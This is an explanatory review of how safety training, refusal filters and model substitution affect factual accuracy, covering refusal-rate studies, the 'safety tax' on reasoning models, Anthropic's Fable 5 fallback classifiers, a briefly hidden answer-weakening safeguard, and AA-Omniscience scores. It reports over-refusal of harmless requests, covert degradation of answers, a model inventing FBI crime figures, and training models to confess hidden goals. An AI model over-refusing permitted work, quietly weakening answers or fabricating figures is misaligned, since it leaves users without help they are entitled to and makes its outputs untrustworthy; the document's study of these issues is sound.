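When Sun and colleagues trained a model on harmful prompts with their own method, its refusals of harmless prompts rose to an average of 47.7% across three tests. They then added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data and rewarded the model for recognizing and answering them. Average refusals of harmless prompts fell to 22.3%, while safe replies to harmful requests fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%. Some of the added prompts came from the same collection as one of the three tests, so the average may overstate the improvement. On XSTest, a separate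 collection, refusals fell from 42% to 10%, still above the original model's 3%.

Refusal training therefore caused these models to withhold harmless answers, and better training examples reduced the problem by about half. Whether refusal training also makes the answers they do give less accurate is a separate question.

### Five measures of trust

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues found that small models lost 25% of their accuracy on TruthfulQA after RLHF or DPO. They also measured four other kinds of trustworthiness, and the results suggest which part of the training data caused the loss.

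The models got better at recognizing immoral behaviour. Given 983 short descriptions of morally wrong actions, they failed to call the action wrong 56.8% of the time before training, 38.3% after RLHF and 40.3% after DPO. The models' use of toxic language, tested by having them finish sentences likely to prompt it, did not clearly change.

Stereotyping got much worse. The researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 biased statements about groups of people. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%. Privacy leaks also rose by 12% in a test where the user told the model a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private and then asked for it back.

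These models became more compliant, and Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness examples taught them to agree with users. If the models had mainly learned to refuse, they should have rejected more of the stereotypes and revealed fewer of the secrets. The researchers thought one pair of answers was likely to harm truthfulness. Both answers were about the best-selling candy in the United States, but neither named a candy.

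So the drop in truthfulness seems more likely to come from training for agreeable chat than from refusal training, though Li and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on the harmlessness examples alone.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

The largest measured losses come from small experiments on reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They trained one version on short refusals, each preceded by the same brief piece of reasoning, and another on SafeChain, a set of examples that reason about the request at length.

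*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* repeated the short-refusal training on the 7-billion-weight version of the model. The researchers then had the model reword the same examples before learning from them.

The averages in the table cover three tests of mathematics and science for the larger model and four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge for the smaller one. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

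| Version | Average accuracy | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, before safety training | 63.4% | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| 32B, short refusals | 32.5% | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| 32B, long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| 7B, before safety training | 57.8% | 39.9% | 55.1% |
| 7B, short refusals | 18.5% | 25.8% | 1.2% |
| 7B, short refusals in its own words | 48.7% | 37.9% | 1.9% |

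Rewording the safety examples recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points that the smaller model had lost on average, and harmful answers fell almost as much as with the original wording. Most of that loss therefore came from how the examples were written, including the uniform reasoning before each refusal, and much less from learning to refuse. Rewording recovered less with two other sets of safety examples, about 58% and 20% of the loss.

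Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a DeepSeek model on SafeChain, whose examples came from a larger DeepSeek model. The trained model lost 1 point on GPQA, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B. But after training, it was also less safe than s1.1-32B, so the familiar wording may have limited the loss partly by changing the model less.

A model can also score low on these tests without having forgotten the facts. One of the other safety sets cut the 7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, to 4.3%. Most questions on that exam have ten options, so guessing on every question would score about 10%. The trained model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Reasoning training may have caused a similar problem, since the model scored only 28.7% before safety training, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%.

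Huang and colleagues report one case in which a model could no longer supply a fact after safety training. When asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, s1.1-32B found it after a long search through its vocabulary. The SafeChain version didn't refuse, but it failed to find the right word. Critics of safety training fear this kind of loss, but this is a single example, and the researchers suggest that weaker reasoning caused it.

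Neither study trained a control copy of the model on harmless questions with the same short, fixed reasoning. Training on such examples might also make a model stop reasoning early and do badly at mathematics.

### Safety training that protects other abilities

Later methods avoid most of the loss. Sun and colleagues train on safety examples and reasoning problems together and compare the changes that each set would make to the weights. Write the safety change as $g_s$ and the reasoning change as $g_r$. When the two conflict, meaning that $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

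$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and training on the reasoning problems would change them by $(1, 0)$, while training on the safety examples would change them by $(-0.5, 1)$. The safety change would partly undo the reasoning change to the first weight. The corrected safety change is $(0, 1)$, which does not affect the first weight and keeps the full change to the second.

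Sun and colleagues trained DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights this way. Average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. The researchers describe this as eliminating the safety tax, but some models scored lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The 14B model fell from 67.7% to 64.6%, and the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, from 86.6% to 85.3%. The 7B model rose from 48.6% to 50.4%.

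The extra reasoning problems complicate the comparison, because practice on them could offset a loss from safety training and keep the average stable. They also protect only the abilities they exercise, which don't directly include recalling an obscure fact such as Bridget Driscoll's year of birth. Still, drops of 1 to 3 points are much smaller than the collapse in the earlier experiments, so a developer can teach a model to refuse with far less loss than Huang and colleagues measured.

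### Making a model more truthful can weaken refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested whether making a model more truthful affects its refusals. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to make it more truthful. Its TruthfulQA score rose, but it refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell very little when the gain in truthfulness was small, but most disappeared at the largest gains.

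The researchers traced the trade-off to the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They estimated how much each head contributed to false answers and to refusals, and found that some contributed to both. Reducing the influence of those heads made false answers less likely but also weakened refusal.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that overly aggressive alignment can suppress a model's knowledge, but their main experiments show that making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals. This doesn't establish their conclusion or the critics' claim that teaching a model to refuse makes it state more falsehoods. The critics' claim is plausible because some attention heads contribute to both refusals and errors, so strengthening a head to increase refusals might also increase errors. Testing the claim would require counting a model's false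 answers before and after refusal training.

One of the paper's examples shows why a model that refuses less is not necessarily more truthful. The ordinary model declines a question about race and crime. The "truthful" reply gives crime rates for six groups and credits them to the FBI, but all six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which strongly suggests that the model made them up.

The detailed analysis uses one small model and TruthfulQA, a 2021 test that barely detected the false biographies in Lin and colleagues' experiments. An appendix reports the same trend in Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion weights. It doesn't give figures for the unadjusted models, so readers can't tell how much the models' refusals weakened.

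Mahmoud and colleagues also found evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. They fine-tuned the Llama model on common-sense questions while blocking changes to the internal features that support refusal. Its TruthfulQA score rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.5%, and it still gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A Qwen model's score rose from 47.3% to 49.3%, with little change in safety.

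### Training for honesty

People who see honesty as part of safety can mean two things by it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a distinction drawn by Evans and colleagues, who call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. By these definitions, a model that has wrongly learned that Luxturna uses AAV9, and tells the student so, is honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a goal because an honest model can still be wrong in this way. *Honesty and Its Limits* argues instead for an idea of honesty that requires more than saying what one believes.

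*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes work by several teams that trained models directly to be honest. OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer. The reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task, so admitting a fault was not penalized, and the confessions left out little of the misbehaviour. Another team trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. This also had a safety benefit, because the models became more willing to admit to hidden goals in adversarial tests.

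These results show that honesty about facts and honesty about conduct can improve together, but not that the models made fewer mistakes. A student who reads the confession can learn that the model was unsure about AAV9, but the model still can't give the correct answer, AAV2, if it never learned it.

Janiak and colleagues found that three preference-training methods made their small model safer without lowering its factuality score. Anthropic also reported improvements in both hallucination and sycophancy for Claude Sonnet 5. This is weaker evidence, because safety training may not have caused the improvements, but it still counts against any fixed trade-off between good conduct and accuracy.

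*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison at a much larger scale. It reports the model's scores before and after its last stage of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 24.9% to 30.1%. The MMLU score barely changed, from 91.0% to 90.8%. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 63.7%.

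Safety training was only one part of that stage, so it may have caused neither the English gain nor the Chinese loss. The 3.2-point drop could also come from refusals rather than new errors.

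## Safety filters and substitute models in commercial products

A safety classifier can block a question or pass it to a weaker model, even when the original model could have answered it correctly. Much of the public evidence on how this works in practice concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026.

### From request to answer

Classifiers check a student's question to Fable and everything else the model will read, including attached files, web search results and saved memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. An innocent question about gene therapy can therefore trigger a filter because of an attached paper.

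*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how this works on a related model, Claude Opus 5. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request. It passes anything suspicious to a second model trained to judge the request and the answer.

Fable answers unless a classifier fires. When one fires in Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model usually answers instead. The student sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the student switches back. In the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, the request is refused by default with a stated reason, but developers can set up fallback so that another model answers instead. Anthropic blocks some requests everywhere with no substitute, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

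App users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword it or send it to a weaker model by hand.

### False positives and the safety margin

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it misses. A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

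Suppose a million biology requests include 100 dangerous ones. A strict filter blocks 99 of those, but also 20% of the harmless requests, or about 200,000. A looser filter blocks 95 of the dangerous requests and 3% of the harmless ones, or about 30,000. The looser filter therefore allows about 170,000 more harmless requests and four more dangerous ones. Nearly everything either filter blocks is harmless because dangerous requests are so rare.

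Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but that the company blocks because they are close to risky ones. At launch, the margin was so wide that Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

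This differs from the over-refusal that a model learns in training. A company can move a filter's boundary without retraining the main model.

### What the tests of Fable 5 measured

The filters made Fable 5 hard to test. Some evaluators let Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and others counted each refusal as a failure. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published both kinds of score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports Vals AI's scores for Fable 5, and the company's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a similar pair for the next version. The Vals Index is the company's overall score across economically useful tasks.

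| Test | Model | With substitute answers | With flagged tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding agents | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second under one method and 94th under another. The two scores together show that the model knows more science than a reader might conclude from the lower score alone.

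If both scores come from the same run, Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly, Opus 4.8 answered another 37.62% correctly, and the remaining 6.82% of answers were wrong. If Fable 5 made all of those errors, it was right on 89% of the questions it answered. If Opus 4.8 made them all, Fable 5 was right on every question it answered, and Opus 4.8 was right on 85% of the questions passed to it. In either case, Fable 5's low score comes mostly from questions it didn't answer, and Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly.

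The higher score shows how the product performs for customers with fallback on, and the lower score shows how it performs with fallback off. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge. Measuring that would require running the same test on Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which outside testers could not get.

On Terminal-Bench, substitute models took over on 23 of 267 tasks. The drop in the score corresponds to 16 tasks, so the final result was correct on 16 of those 23.

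How often the filters fired depended heavily on the subject:

- Anthropic estimated that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.
- Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded it on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly science questions.
- On a set of realistic office tasks, Artificial Analysis recorded only 2%.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the rate was 9%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports.
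- Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

These figures are consistent because most sessions have nothing to do with biology, but a biologist can learn very little from an average across all users.

Fable 5's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, are hard to interpret because they include work by a second model. The evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 halfway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. Those rates imply that only about 15% of tasks involved a switch, so either the 35% counts something broader or one of the figures is wrong. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% also doesn't reliably show how the two models compare, because the tasks Opus 4.8 took over were mostly scientific and may have been harder.

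How often a model refuses also depends on its harness, the program that gives it tools and instructions. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one biology test, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. For Opus 5 the pattern was mostly reversed, with more refusals in Claude Code. A refusal rate for Fable 5.1 is therefore incomplete without the name of the harness.

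### The undisclosed limit on AI development

Users at least know what happened when a fallback comes with a notice. For about a day after launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that operated without notifying users.

Anthropic's launch post listed filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The system card added a fourth safeguard, for requests to help develop frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reprints the passage. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adding a small amount of extra training.

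Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. AI laboratories probably send far more than average, which would lower that share, but it could still be much higher than 0.03% for the people affected.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage".

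*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that hidden limits make the model's answers harder to trust. A researcher who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who gets a poor answer from Fable 5 can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or held back on purpose. Even an answer that looks good might have been better without the safeguards. The boundary of "frontier development" is also blurry, so people in neighbouring fields, including AI safety, could not tell whether the limit applied to them. Users also couldn't report false positives they didn't notice, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier filters.

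In the system card, Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. First, it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Second, the developers it worried about most were the least likely to obey its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to build competing models.

Both reasons explain why a company might restrict such requests, but not why it would hide the restriction. The essay suggests that the company may hide it because people trying to get around a filter learn from each visible block, but learn much less from a slightly worse answer. The essay also points out that this reasoning would apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic chose visible fallback.

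On June 10 Anthropic reversed the policy. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The next day, it revised the system card to say that these requests, like the others, would fall back to an Opus model. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

One reader of the essay soon encountered the new filter when Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader thought the work was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

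The episode shows that a company can secretly weaken a model's answers, and that a user who looks only at the answers may be unable to detect it. It concerned one narrow subject, and it is not evidence that Fable 5 ever secretly weakened its answers about medicine or history.

### Retuning the biology filter

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules that define blocked content, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and gives health professionals more help with clinical work.

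Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but didn't give a miss rate for either version in the announcement. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted because they are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A request about such venom could come from a drug company or from a poisoner, and a competent poisoner would disguise the request as drug research.

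Anthropic argues that false positives waste users' time, while a single false negative could contribute to a catastrophe. This argument depends on the claim that Fable 5 could give an attacker real help, and Anthropic offers some experimental evidence for it. Six small teams with access to Mythos 5 had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three teams included plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise.

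Six teams is a very small sample, and their task was beneficial. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapon, though with less confidence than for earlier models. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the same assessment for Mythos 5.1, objects that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent review of the biological and chemical risks.

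Some biologists think the filters still block far too much. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Opus 5 wrote a report that Quick, an expert in the method, graded at 75%, and two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85% at its highest setting.

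This comparison used one question and one grader, who apparently knew which model had written each report. It shows that blocking this particular request gave very little protection, since anyone can download a model that answers it. It is weaker evidence about long and difficult research tasks, which worry Anthropic most.

### The rules in late 2026

Filters now differ between models from the same company. The table combines the rules for Fable 5.2 with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

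| Request | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and school biology | Usually answers | Answers | Answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 often answers instead | Opus 5 answers instead | No fallback |
| Offensive hacking techniques | Opus 4.8 answers instead | Opus 4.8 may answer instead | Opus 4.8 may answer instead |
| A few frontier AI development tasks | Opus 5 answers instead | Opus 5 answers instead | No fallback |
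| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A virologist may gain nothing by paying for a newer model, because Opus 5 will still write many of the answers. The substitute models have their own filters and can refuse too.

Researchers who need more access can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets vetted organizations use Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. These include Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. Because the program verifies organizations, students and independent scholars without a laboratory's backing are unlikely to qualify.

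The benefit of access to Mythos over Fable depends on the work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For protein design, the page lists a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI and Google

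OpenAI also restricts its models' answers on biology and chemistry. In July 2025 it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in those fields and turned on the matching safeguards, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company had no definitive evidence of the danger. OpenAI's flagship models are trained to refuse some requests, and automated monitors can block unsafe answers as the model writes them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

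OpenAI offers two ways around its safety filters. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms for using OpenAI's mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, describe a legitimate research purpose, and agree to report any unauthorized access within 24 hours. For more advanced work, OpenAI offers approved organizations a separate series of models called GPT-Rosalind.

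OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company built the model by giving GPT-5.5 extra biology training and teaching it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model has no real-time blocking, but it still refuses requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. It scored 53.3% on a test of fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5. The extra biology training could also explain this gap, so it doesn't measure how much refusals lower GPT-5.5's score.

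Google's models seem to restrict biology less. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused far fewer prompts, both harmless and dual-use, than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. But this result comes from a single preview model, and the tests don't distinguish refusals Google trained into the model from blocks by an outside filter.

### When the answering model changes

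A scholar who reports that "Claude Fable 5.2 gave this answer" may be wrong about which model gave it. The apps label a substituted answer, but the label is easy to lose when someone copies the text into a file. At launch, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had written it.

The substitution also depends on the subject of the question, which can distort a study. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to sort 1,000 abstracts into positive and null results, and Opus 5 handles the 200 that are about virology. If Fable labels 60% of any batch positive and Opus 5 labels 70% positive, the study will find a higher rate of positive results in virology than in other fields, even if the true rates are the same.

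Someone who repeats the study later may get a different mixture of models, because companies can retune a filter at any time without changing the model's name, as Anthropic did in August. Constantinides and Quick report that in a single week Claude Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of DNA sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

The same model can also respond differently to the same prompt depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic says it is refining its Opus safeguards partly by considering how much it trusts an account.

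Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 entirely for a time soon after launch, and during that period nobody outside the company could repeat a test on it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract puzzles, had not carried out its verified tests on the model because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

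Recording which model wrote each answer lets a researcher later find the answers that came from the substitute. Turning off automatic switching prevents substitution, but in the example the virology abstracts would then have no labels, and the study would cover only the other 800.

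## What factual accuracy tests measure and where models stand

A model's score on a factual test depends on the facts it can recall and on how the test counts wrong answers, blanks and blocked questions. For example, AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks models by three measures, and a model can come first on one and near the bottom on another.

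### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of the test in *AA-Omniscience*. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know, such as the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

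The agent also rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. To make sure the questions were hard enough, it tried them on models from many companies. Error rates on this test are therefore much higher than a user would see on everyday questions.

Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into four groups. On a question about coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

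With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ unattempted answers, the three measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score subtracts one point per error, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't get right. At a rate of 50%, the model gave a false answer to half of those questions and a partial answer or none to the other half. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false, because its denominator leaves out the correct ones.

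### How the measure changes the ranking

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Out of every 100 questions, then, it got 79 right and $79 - 67 = 12$ wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9. Its hallucination rate is $12/(12+9)$, or about 57%. (Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

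Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon the frontier model "least likely to hallucinate". A reader comparing Fable's 57% with Carbon's 4% might conclude that Fable makes things up fourteen times as often.

Carbon gives fewer false answers than Fable 5.2, but also fewer correct ones. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's accuracy can't be above about 65%. If it were 55%, then out of every 100 questions Carbon would answer 55 correctly, give false answers to about 2 (4% of the other 45), and give partial answers or none to 43. That would be 10 fewer false answers than Fable and 24 fewer correct ones.

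Which model is better then depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With one point off per error, Fable scores 67 and Carbon 53. With three points off, Carbon leads by about 50 to 43. Fable would suit someone who checks every answer before using it, and Carbon would suit someone who can't check.

The instruction to answer only if confident also doesn't specify how confident a model must be, so the cut-off can differ between models. Carbon's low hallucination rate could come from a stricter cut-off, more accurate confidence estimates, or both. The reasoning setting also seems to affect the rate. At Carbon's launch in October, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026) reported a rate of 11%, probably at the high setting that Artificial Analysis used for its launch results.

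The first published results show the same problem, with complete figures. The table gives counts for four models, calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates in Jackson and colleagues' paper.

| Per 100 questions, November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39 | 39 | 36 | 16 |
| Wrong | 49 | 39 | 31 | 22 |
| Partly correct or no answer | 12 | 22 | 33 | 62 |
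| Net score | −10 | 0 | 5 | −6 |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 64% | 48% | 26% |
| Wrong share of right and wrong answers | 56% | 50% | 46% | 58% |

Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but the answers it gave were the most likely to be false. It had much less factual knowledge, so even its cautious answers were often wrong. The last row, which is not one of Artificial Analysis' measures, shows the share of a model's answers that were false. A student deciding whether to believe an answer needs this figure, which is $12/(79+12)$, or 13%, for Fable 5.2.

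A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Very small models come close to declining every question. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

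The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learns to correctly answer one question in every 100 that it used to abstain on. It still gets 12 wrong, but the number it doesn't answer correctly falls from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate (100% minus the rate) a weight of 5%. The improvement would therefore reduce the points Fable gets from these two measures from 10.04 to 10.00.

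### Scores since November 2025

| Date | Question set | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | First version | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 26% |
| April 2026 | First version | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| August 2026 | First version | Claude Fable 5, 43 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
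| December 2026 | v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the benchmark launched. A year later, the leading model gives more than six right answers for every wrong one.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or had errors. Models scored 2 points lower on average on the new set of 3,000 questions, so the change can't explain the rise from 43 to 67 and may make it look slightly smaller. The day before Carbon's launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the new set, at 48. Carbon then took first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 overtook it within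 weeks.

Most of the gain came from answering more questions correctly. The leading model's wrong answers fell from 31 per 100 questions for Opus 4.1 to 22 for Fable 5 and 12 for Fable 5.2, while its hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 63% and then fell to 57%. When Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time, even though the prompt discourages this. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because the fewer questions they miss are presumably harder and may have especially convincing wrong answers.

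GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of a model that answers many questions correctly but rarely declines to answer the rest. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from April 2026 lists its accuracy as 57%, the highest of any model at the time, but its net score as only 20. It therefore got about 37 questions in 100 wrong and left only 6 unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 43 questions it didn't answer correctly, was 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was less accurate, but its net score was 13 points higher.

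The best models are also worse at recalling facts than at reasoning. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 got 58% and GPT-6 Astra got 50%.

An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. In November 2025, Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science even though another model had the best overall score.

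### Asking the same question again

Artificial Analysis puts each question to a model once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times for a sample of models and found that the net score barely changed. Individual answers could still vary, since a model that gets 79 questions right in every run could be getting a different 79 each time. A person who asks a question once can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

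The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for its first report on the subject, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 of those questions by hand on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

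The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. They sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations. (Patients pay for prescriptions in England, for example, but not in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.) In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

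Twenty-two questions are too few to rank chatbots, but hand grading catches problems that a one-line answer key would miss, such as a statement that is true in England but false in Scotland.

Google DeepMind researchers measured consistency on a larger scale in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, in which the wording or the picture changes but the task stays the same. Each of 18 models tried every prompt six times, without tools.

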